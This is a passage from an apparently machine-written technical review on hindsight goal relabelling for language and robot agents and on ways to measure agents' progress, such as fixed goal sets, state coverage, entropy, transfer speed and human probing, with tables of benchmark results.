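AgentHER trains a model on relabelled runs, whereas the system in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* only adds lessons from them to the agent's knowledge base. The system samples equal numbers of passing and failing runs. For each failure, a language model writes a new task to suit the run, and the agent attempts that task from scratch. The additional successes therefore come from new episodes, but on tasks that the model wrote to fit what the agent already does.

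The passing share of the data rose to about two-thirds before the agent had received any advice, only because some of its tasks now suited it better. (The reported figures don't quite fit together. The paper says that about half of the failures became passes, which would give 75% if they replaced the old records. Adding all the new attempts to the old records would leave the share at 50%.)

The next table gives success on separate test tasks, with and without relabelled runs in the knowledge base. OSWorld tests computer use, τ²-Bench tests customer service with software tools, and SpreadsheetBench tests spreadsheet editing.

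| Benchmark | No knowledge base | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, with o3 | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Relabelling helped in every row, but success on the tasks used to build the knowledge base did not improve consistently. It rose from 78% to 84% on OSWorld, and fell from 78% to 73% on τ²-Bench and from 83% to 77% on SpreadsheetBench. Each benchmark had only 20 or 30 such tasks, so these changes are noisy.

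The comparison doesn't control for extra data. On OSWorld, relabelling added about ten agent runs to the original 20. Ten more runs on ordinary tasks might also have helped, so measuring how much the new goals contributed would require a comparison with a version that included those runs.

### Back to the task the robot could not do

Xu and colleagues, whose robot put the tape in the bowl instead of the green container, test whether practising such accidental tasks helps with the original one. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the robot learns nothing from them.

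When a group of attempts does badly, their program picks one failed attempt and has a vision-language model write an instruction that describes what the robot did. The model then scores every attempt in the group against that instruction. The robot trains on both the original and the new instruction, but all the success rates below are for the original one.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot initially never closed the microwave, and training with GRPO alone left its success rate at zero. With relabelling, the success rate reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. The relabelled attempts included putting a mug into the microwave and pulling its door open, which is nearly the opposite of closing it. On a physical robot arm, the policy had learned nine other tasks from demonstrations but could not put the green container in the bowl. After 160 practice attempts, it succeeded 56%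 of the time with relabelling and 22% with GRPO alone.

The robot could easily have become good at handling mugs without getting better at closing the microwave. Xu and colleagues checked for this and found that, by the end of training, the robot no longer reached for the mug when told to close the microwave.

Further experiments tested simpler explanations on a wider set of simulated tasks. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring attempts under the original instruction, and assigning random rewards each improved only slightly on GRPO. Training longer on the same attempts gave a slight improvement at best. In the microwave task, shuffling the new instructions among groups while keeping the attempts and rewards the same reduced success from 94% to 0%.

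That result is much sharper than that of AgentHER's random-prompt control, which kept part of the gain. One possible reason is that Ding's models could learn general skills, such as operating a website, from almost any trajectory. The robot started with no success on the microwave, so it depended on the new instructions to learn what its movements had accomplished.

#### A negative result from imitation

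The same paper contains a clear failure of relabelling. Xu and colleagues adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, an earlier method for language models, so that the robot imitated each relabelled trajectory. After 20 training steps on ten simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 1.5% of the time. GRPO without relabelling reached 22.8%, and their own method reached 29.1%.

Imitation also did badly in the earlier robot experiments when the learner copied every relabelled episode, useful or not. But the imitation-only version of AgentHER did well, perhaps because it first discarded the worst failures and also learned from genuine successes. The robot comparison may be a little unfair to the older method, which was not designed for this setting.

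### Environments where new goals helped less

In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) let a language model rewrite the agent's steps as well as its goal. Their method, ECHO, stores the new plan in the agent's memory without changing its weights. In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way, so ECHO wrote a plan for picking up the star.

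Such a plan describes something the agent never did, so a judge can't confirm it from the trajectory alone. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of these plans, and it reached the goal with 34 (85%). Two failures came from impossible steps in the plan, and four from the agent not following it. This success rate is close to a measure of relabelled-goal success, except that the agent has instructions to help it.

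ECHO's average reward on the grid-world tasks was 80% higher than a standard agent's. Each world had only four objects, and the agent received 16 requests, each to pick up one of them. Almost any object it noticed would be requested later, so the relabelled goals were practically the same as the target goals.

ECHO did less well on the second test, in which the agent had to answer questions by contacting simulated colleagues who each held part of the information. It again beat the standard agent, but its accuracy was 4.6% below that of the best alternative, Reflexion, in which the agent writes itself general notes after each attempt. ECHO still saved about 1.6 messages per question. The questions vary more than requests for four objects, which may make a plan for one goal less useful for the next.

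*State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between environments, but used achieved goals in another way. A program explores a text-based world by acting at random and records what it observes. The agent then practises reaching those observations in new episodes, so it trains on goals the program has reached but never on relabelled trajectories. The researchers tested the agent on human-written tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld).

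| Model and environment | Before training | After practice on reached states | After training on human tasks only | After practice, then human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 33.5% | 44.9% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6% | 21.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 75.2% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5% | 33.1% | 52.1% | 56.0% |

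Practice helped the smaller model a good deal in the household, but in the laboratory its success rate fell by 2.6 points. With 800 test tasks, a fall of that size could be due to chance, so this looks more like a null result than evidence that practice did harm.

The last two columns show that the same practice, followed by training on human-written tasks, led to a final score 5.9 points higher than training on those tasks alone, which complicates even the null result. Practice on reached states may have taught the model things about the laboratory that it could use only after learning what people ask for. But the researchers did not match the amount of computation, and the model that practised had more training in total, which may account for some of the difference.

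## Objections to measuring progress on fixed goals

Holding out target goals and reporting success on them separately works only if somebody knows beforehand what the agent should be able to do, and for some agents nobody knows this. Even a carefully chosen set of goals can be too hard, too easy, out of date or wrong.

### Agents that are meant to find their own skills

The survey by Colas and colleagues covers agents that build up a repertoire of skills in an open-ended environment. Nobody assigns these agents goals, so there is no designer's distribution of goals to test them on. The range of possible behaviour may also be too large for an experimenter to list, which the survey calls perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents. An experimenter can still test an agent on goals held out from training, but the choice of goals will reflect what the experimenter finds relevant. A test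 of block stacking won't show that an agent has learned to juggle, a problem the survey compares to judging a fish by how well it climbs trees.

Success on later, externally chosen tasks has the same problem. Colas and colleagues regard it as a proxy for what the agent has learned, not as the objective, because people don't discover skills with a specific future task in mind.

A fixed set of goals reflects the experimenter's idea of what is relevant. This is a good reason not to define progress as success on that set, but a weaker reason not to report it, because the experimenter's idea of relevance has an influence even without a fixed set. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains an agent that sets its own goals, but people choose the function that turns states into goals, and the paper acknowledges that this choice treats some behaviours as more worth mastering than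 others. A published list of test goals at least lets readers see such a preference.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), which shares some authors with the survey, argues that an agent which ignored everyone else's needs would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". It proposes agents that choose their own goals but respond to teaching. People who teach an agent have goals in mind for it, and it makes sense to test the agent on them.

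#### Fifty thousand goals and a score of zero

A fixed set of goals can also measure an agent without directing its training. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied agents in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a science laboratory. Each goal is a phrase, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when the phrase appears in the description of the room. The agent can't aim for the highest average success over all possible goals, because it doesn't know the goals until it discovers them. The researchers say the experimenter can use this average afterwards to describe what the agent has learned.

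In one experiment, researchers chose 14 goals of interest, leading up to freezing and boiling water. After each episode, a program called the "social peer" relabelled it with whichever of the 14 the agent had achieved. Agents trained this way scored 72 out of 100 on the 14 goals. In another version, the program relabelled each episode with every goal the agent had achieved, including endless arrangements of containers inside other containers. That agent discovered about 50,000 goals but scored zero on the 14.

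The researchers think the agent hardly ever trained on the few useful episodes because the other episodes far outnumbered them. They stopped this version at 400,000 steps, half the usual length, so it might have learned something later. Still, a lab that counted discovered goals would have thought this agent was doing very well.

### Progress that a hard target doesn't register

An agent that can fill a sink with water but not boil it scores zero on "boil water", the same as an agent that can do nothing. A lab that measured only success on the hard target might abandon a run that was about to succeed.

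One remedy is to fix several sets of goals, graded from easy to hard, before training starts. Teodorescu and colleagues roughly gauge the difficulty of goals in their kitchen environment by counting what a random agent achieved in 800,000 steps. It encountered an open, empty freezer 4,975 times, water 473 times and a running sink with water in it 68 times. It never encountered any of the hard goals, which all require getting water first.

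The lab should report each set separately, so that success on the easy ones can't hide a zero on the real target.

Teodorescu and colleagues report one score for all 14 goals and another for the hard ones. The table gives the scores for five of the nine versions they tested, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Version of the agent | All 14 goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 4.2 ± 3.3 | 0 |
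| Replays common goals more often than rare ones | 50.3 ± 8.8 | 17.2 ± 36.4 |
| Standard version | 71.9 ± 16.5 | 50.5 ± 47.5 |
| Takes five random actions after each attempt | 80.2 ± 12.4 | 59.1 ± 44.5 |
| Also chains goals together and prefers those of medium difficulty | 87.3 ± 5.0 | 76.4 ± 36.5 |

The two columns rank all nine versions, including these, in the same order. Part of this agreement is automatic because the first score includes the hard goals.

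The spread between runs is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 47.5 around an average of 50.5 is close to the maximum possible, so most runs of the standard version must have ended near 0 or near 100 on the hard goals. Their scores on all 14 goals varied much less, which suggests that even the runs that failed on the hard goals had learned many of the easy ones. Agents trained in the same way can therefore do well on easy goals and still differ widely on hard ones. The researchers attribute the spread to luck, since an agent that happens to reach the easiest goals early has a large advantage in finding the rest.

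A higher score on an easy set of goals shows that the agent has taken a step that may lead to the target, but not when or whether it will get there. The value of that step depends on how the goals are related. An agent must get water before it can boil it, but a robot arm can become perfect at pushing boxes without ever lifting one. If an easy goal is a prerequisite for the hard one, a score of zero on it is more informative than a high score, because zero rules out success on the hard goal for now. The designer has to check that the easy goal is a prerequisite, since ScienceWorld lets agents reach some goals out of the expected order.

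### Sets that saturate, get tuned to or go out of date

A fixed set of goals becomes less useful over time. Once every agent scores 98%, researchers can no longer use the set to tell which agent is better. Labs also try many designs on the same goals and keep the ones that score best, which gradually fits the designs to the test even if no test goal is used in training. Users' needs change too, so the score for boxes matters little to a warehouse that has switched to bags.

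The obvious answer is to replace the set from time to time. A lab should publish the schedule beforehand, because otherwise it could switch sets whenever the results were disappointing. What it should replace the set with depends on the problem:

- To check for tuning, it can draw new goals from the same distribution. If an agent scores 90% on 200 old goals and 80% on 200 new ones, the gap of 10 points is an estimate of how much tuning has inflated the old score, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.
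- New goals of the same kind don't help with saturation, which requires harder ones.
- If users now ask for different things, the lab may only need to reweight the success rates it already has for each goal. It needs new goals for requests that the old set didn't cover.

If a lab changes to a harder set of goals in June, for example, it should score the same agents on both the old and new sets at that time.

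| Saved agent | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 30% |
| June | 96% | 45% |
| December | not tested | 60% |

If the lab had tested each agent only on the set in use at the time, with the old set still in use in June, it would have published success rates of 90%, 96% and 60%, and the agent would seem to have become much worse by December. Testing the June agent on both sets shows that success on the new goals rose by 15 points between June and December. Testing the January agent on the new goals shows that success on them also rose by 15 points between January and June. The rise on the old set over those months was only 6 points because that set was nearly saturated.

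The overlap doesn't provide a way to convert old scores into new ones, because the gap between the two sets varies by agent. It is 60 points for the January agent and 51 for the June agent, and it might be different again for an agent with another design. The lab should publish two separate series instead of joining them into one curve.

The old set is also worth running for a while after the changeover, to check whether the agent is forgetting what it learned. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) used the same 20 images throughout training to test agents that choose their own goals, and two of the agents got worse as training went on. A test that changed with the goals the agents chose could easily have missed this.

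### When the goal itself was wrong

Sometimes a designer should change the goal because it was impossible or was never what anyone wanted. Counting failures at such a goal does not measure the agent's progress.

Teodorescu and colleagues deliberately gave an agent impossible goals by adding 100 made-up substances to the 14 goals of interest and choosing goals at random from the combined list. The agent still scored 67.7 on the 14 real goals, not significantly different from the standard version's 71.9. The researchers conclude that impossible goals can be harmless in training, as long as they lead to varied behaviour and the relabelling is helpful.

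Impossible goals would distort the scores in a test. If all 114 goals had counted equally, a perfect agent would have scored 12% and this one about 8%. Removing the made-up substances would have raised its score from about 8% to 68% without any learning. The lab would be right to remove them, but it should not present the increase as progress.

A lab that revises its set of fixed goals can announce the revision, explain it, give the new set a version number and rescore the earlier results. How much work the rescoring takes depends on what changed. If the lab drops a goal, it can recompute the old averages from its records for each goal. If it changes the tolerance, it needs the final states of the old episodes. If it adds a goal, it has to run the saved agents again.

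An undocumented revision changes the test without changing its name. Even a documented change can mislead people who compare only the headline scores, as could easily happen with the three versions of "pick and place". Relabelling test episodes would be the extreme case, since it revises the goal after every failure.

An agent's failure is poor evidence that a goal was impossible. AgentHER, for example, replaced a request for stale GitLab issues even though the request probably had an answer. Better evidence would come from the rules of the environment, or from a person who tries the task. Kovač and colleagues left a television out of their test images because it shows one of 50,000 pictures at random and the agent can't control which. They could justify that decision without looking at any agent's score.

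### State coverage

Colas and colleagues list several other ways to assess agents that set their own goals. One is state coverage, the share of possible states that the agent has visited. It differs from coverage of the target goals, since an agent can visit most of a maze without reaching the target room.

State coverage shows when an agent is stuck near its starting point. It is most useful when the target could be anywhere. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) tests language-model agents in an environment with valuable balls in random places, so a good explorer has to look everywhere. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) argues for coverage on grounds of efficiency. An agent that has learned to explore a building can be the starting point for many later tasks there, so the initial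 training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

Coverage and later success often rise together. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compares types of random movement for collecting navigation data in simulation. With white noise, in which each movement is independent of the last, the robot tended to get stuck near the edges. The paper's preferred noise covered the area better, and with that method the trained robot's success rate rose steadily as the data increased from one hour to three.

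Coverage can rise while success falls. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trained two agents to cross a four-room maze. One combined PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The other, SGCRL, had no bonus and always pursued the single target goal. The researchers then added a meaningless random number to what the agents observed in one room, a kind of distraction known as a "noisy TV".

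| Agent | Coverage, ordinary maze | Coverage, noisy maze | Success, ordinary maze | Fall in success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with novelty bonus | 82% | 91% | 90% | about 11% |
| SGCRL | 90% | 36% | 98% | about 8% |

The two coverage columns use different grids. The ordinary maze has 121 cells and the noisy one has 371, because the same place counts as a new cell when the random number changes. An agent could cover two-thirds of the noisy maze just by collecting the 250 extra cells, all of them in a room that doesn't contain the goal. Comparing the two agents within the noisy maze avoids this problem, and there the agent with much higher coverage succeeded less often.

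Coverage can be misleading even without added noise. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four exploration bonuses on small grid puzzles. When the agents observed the grid as simple codes, DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart, had the highest coverage on three of the four puzzles. It also generally earned the lowest task reward, less than PPO with no bonus. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged DIAYN, which spent 25 million of its 40 million training frames without any task reward. A bonus for rarely visited states performed best and also covered the grids quickly.

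One could count only the states that matter. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) points out that covering everything may be impossible or very wasteful, and directs exploration towards behaviour that appears in demonstrations. That seems sensible, but somebody has to choose the demonstrations, so the count would again depend on the experimenter's idea of relevance.

### Entropy of visited states

Coverage counts a state that the agent visited once the same as one that it visits all the time. Entropy takes frequency into account:

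H = −Σ_s p(s) · log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. It is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly, so it can detect an agent that has been everywhere once but spends nearly all its time in one corner.

The television in the experiment by Kovač and colleagues is a trap for any agent that seeks variety, because the agent can raise the entropy of what it sees much further by watching television than by exploring all three rooms. With natural logarithms, an even spread over the television's 50,000 pictures has an entropy of log 50,000, or about 10.8, compared with about 2.6 for an even spread over views of the 14 objects in the environment.

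The researchers showed how agents that pursue variety behave, though they didn't report entropy. One agent favoured goals that looked unusual, and 80% of the goals it chose were television pictures. After 1,000 rounds of training, it scored 0.15 out of 1 on the 20 test images. The score measures how well the objects in view match those in the goal. When the researchers restricted the same agent to kinds of goal on which its performance was improving or worsening, it chose the television 10% of the time and scored 0.48.

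*CIG* (2026) builds a similar trap into grid puzzles, where an agent gets a new random picture whenever it takes an action that is useless for the task. Measuring entropy over the agent's position alone would avoid both traps, but would also leave out anything the agent learned to do with objects.

Entropy of visited states also differs from policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's actions are. In the experiments by Kayal and colleagues, policy entropy fell quickly for the most successful agent as it settled on a solution. When the agents had to learn from images, most kept a high policy entropy and failed.

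### Transfer speed

Another option is to let the agent explore without rewards, then give it a task and see how quickly it learns. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, built a benchmark this way, partly because they thought it was hard to find a general measure of how varied an agent's data are. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps, then has 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks, such as making a simulated body walk or jump. Its score is its performance as a percentage of what an ordinary agent achieves after training on the task for 2 million steps.

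The best methods scored 40–70%. When agents observed exact positions instead of images, starting from an untrained network was competitive with most of the methods. In 9 of 18 experiments, longer exploration either didn't help or lowered the final score. This seems to be a weakness of those methods rather than of exploration in general, because *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports that longer exploration continued to help a different method, especially up to 4 million steps.

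Transfer speed can reveal preparation that target success misses. For example, the smaller State2State model's practice in the laboratory seemed to help only after further training on human-written tasks. But speed can also improve without raising final success, as when one agent reaches 50% success after 20,000 steps and another after 60,000, and neither ever gets past 50%.

Measuring transfer speed still involves fixed goals, since Laskin and colleagues had to choose the 12 tasks. The lab measures how quickly the agent learns those tasks instead of how often it succeeds at them.

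### Human probing

Colas and colleagues would ideally have people interact with a trained agent, set it goals, look for what it is good at, and judge how broad and deep its abilities are. Of the four alternatives, only this one could reveal a skill nobody had thought to test, such as juggling.

Testers can distort the success rate by adapting their requests to the agent. Suppose they spend a day with an arm that succeeds at 90% of box pushes but can't lift boxes. In the morning, half of their requests are for lifts, and the arm succeeds 45% of the time. By the afternoon they have learned what it can do, only one request in ten is for a lift, and it succeeds 81% of the time. The arm hasn't become better at either task, so the whole increase comes from the change in requests. Even careful testers will tend to produce this effect if they are looking for the agent's strengths.

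Probing is better for finding goals than for measuring progress. If the testers record each request and its starting position, the lab can add the interesting requests to the next version of its fixed set and run earlier agents on them. The set still reflects what people find relevant, but it can now include skills they noticed only after seeing the agent use them.
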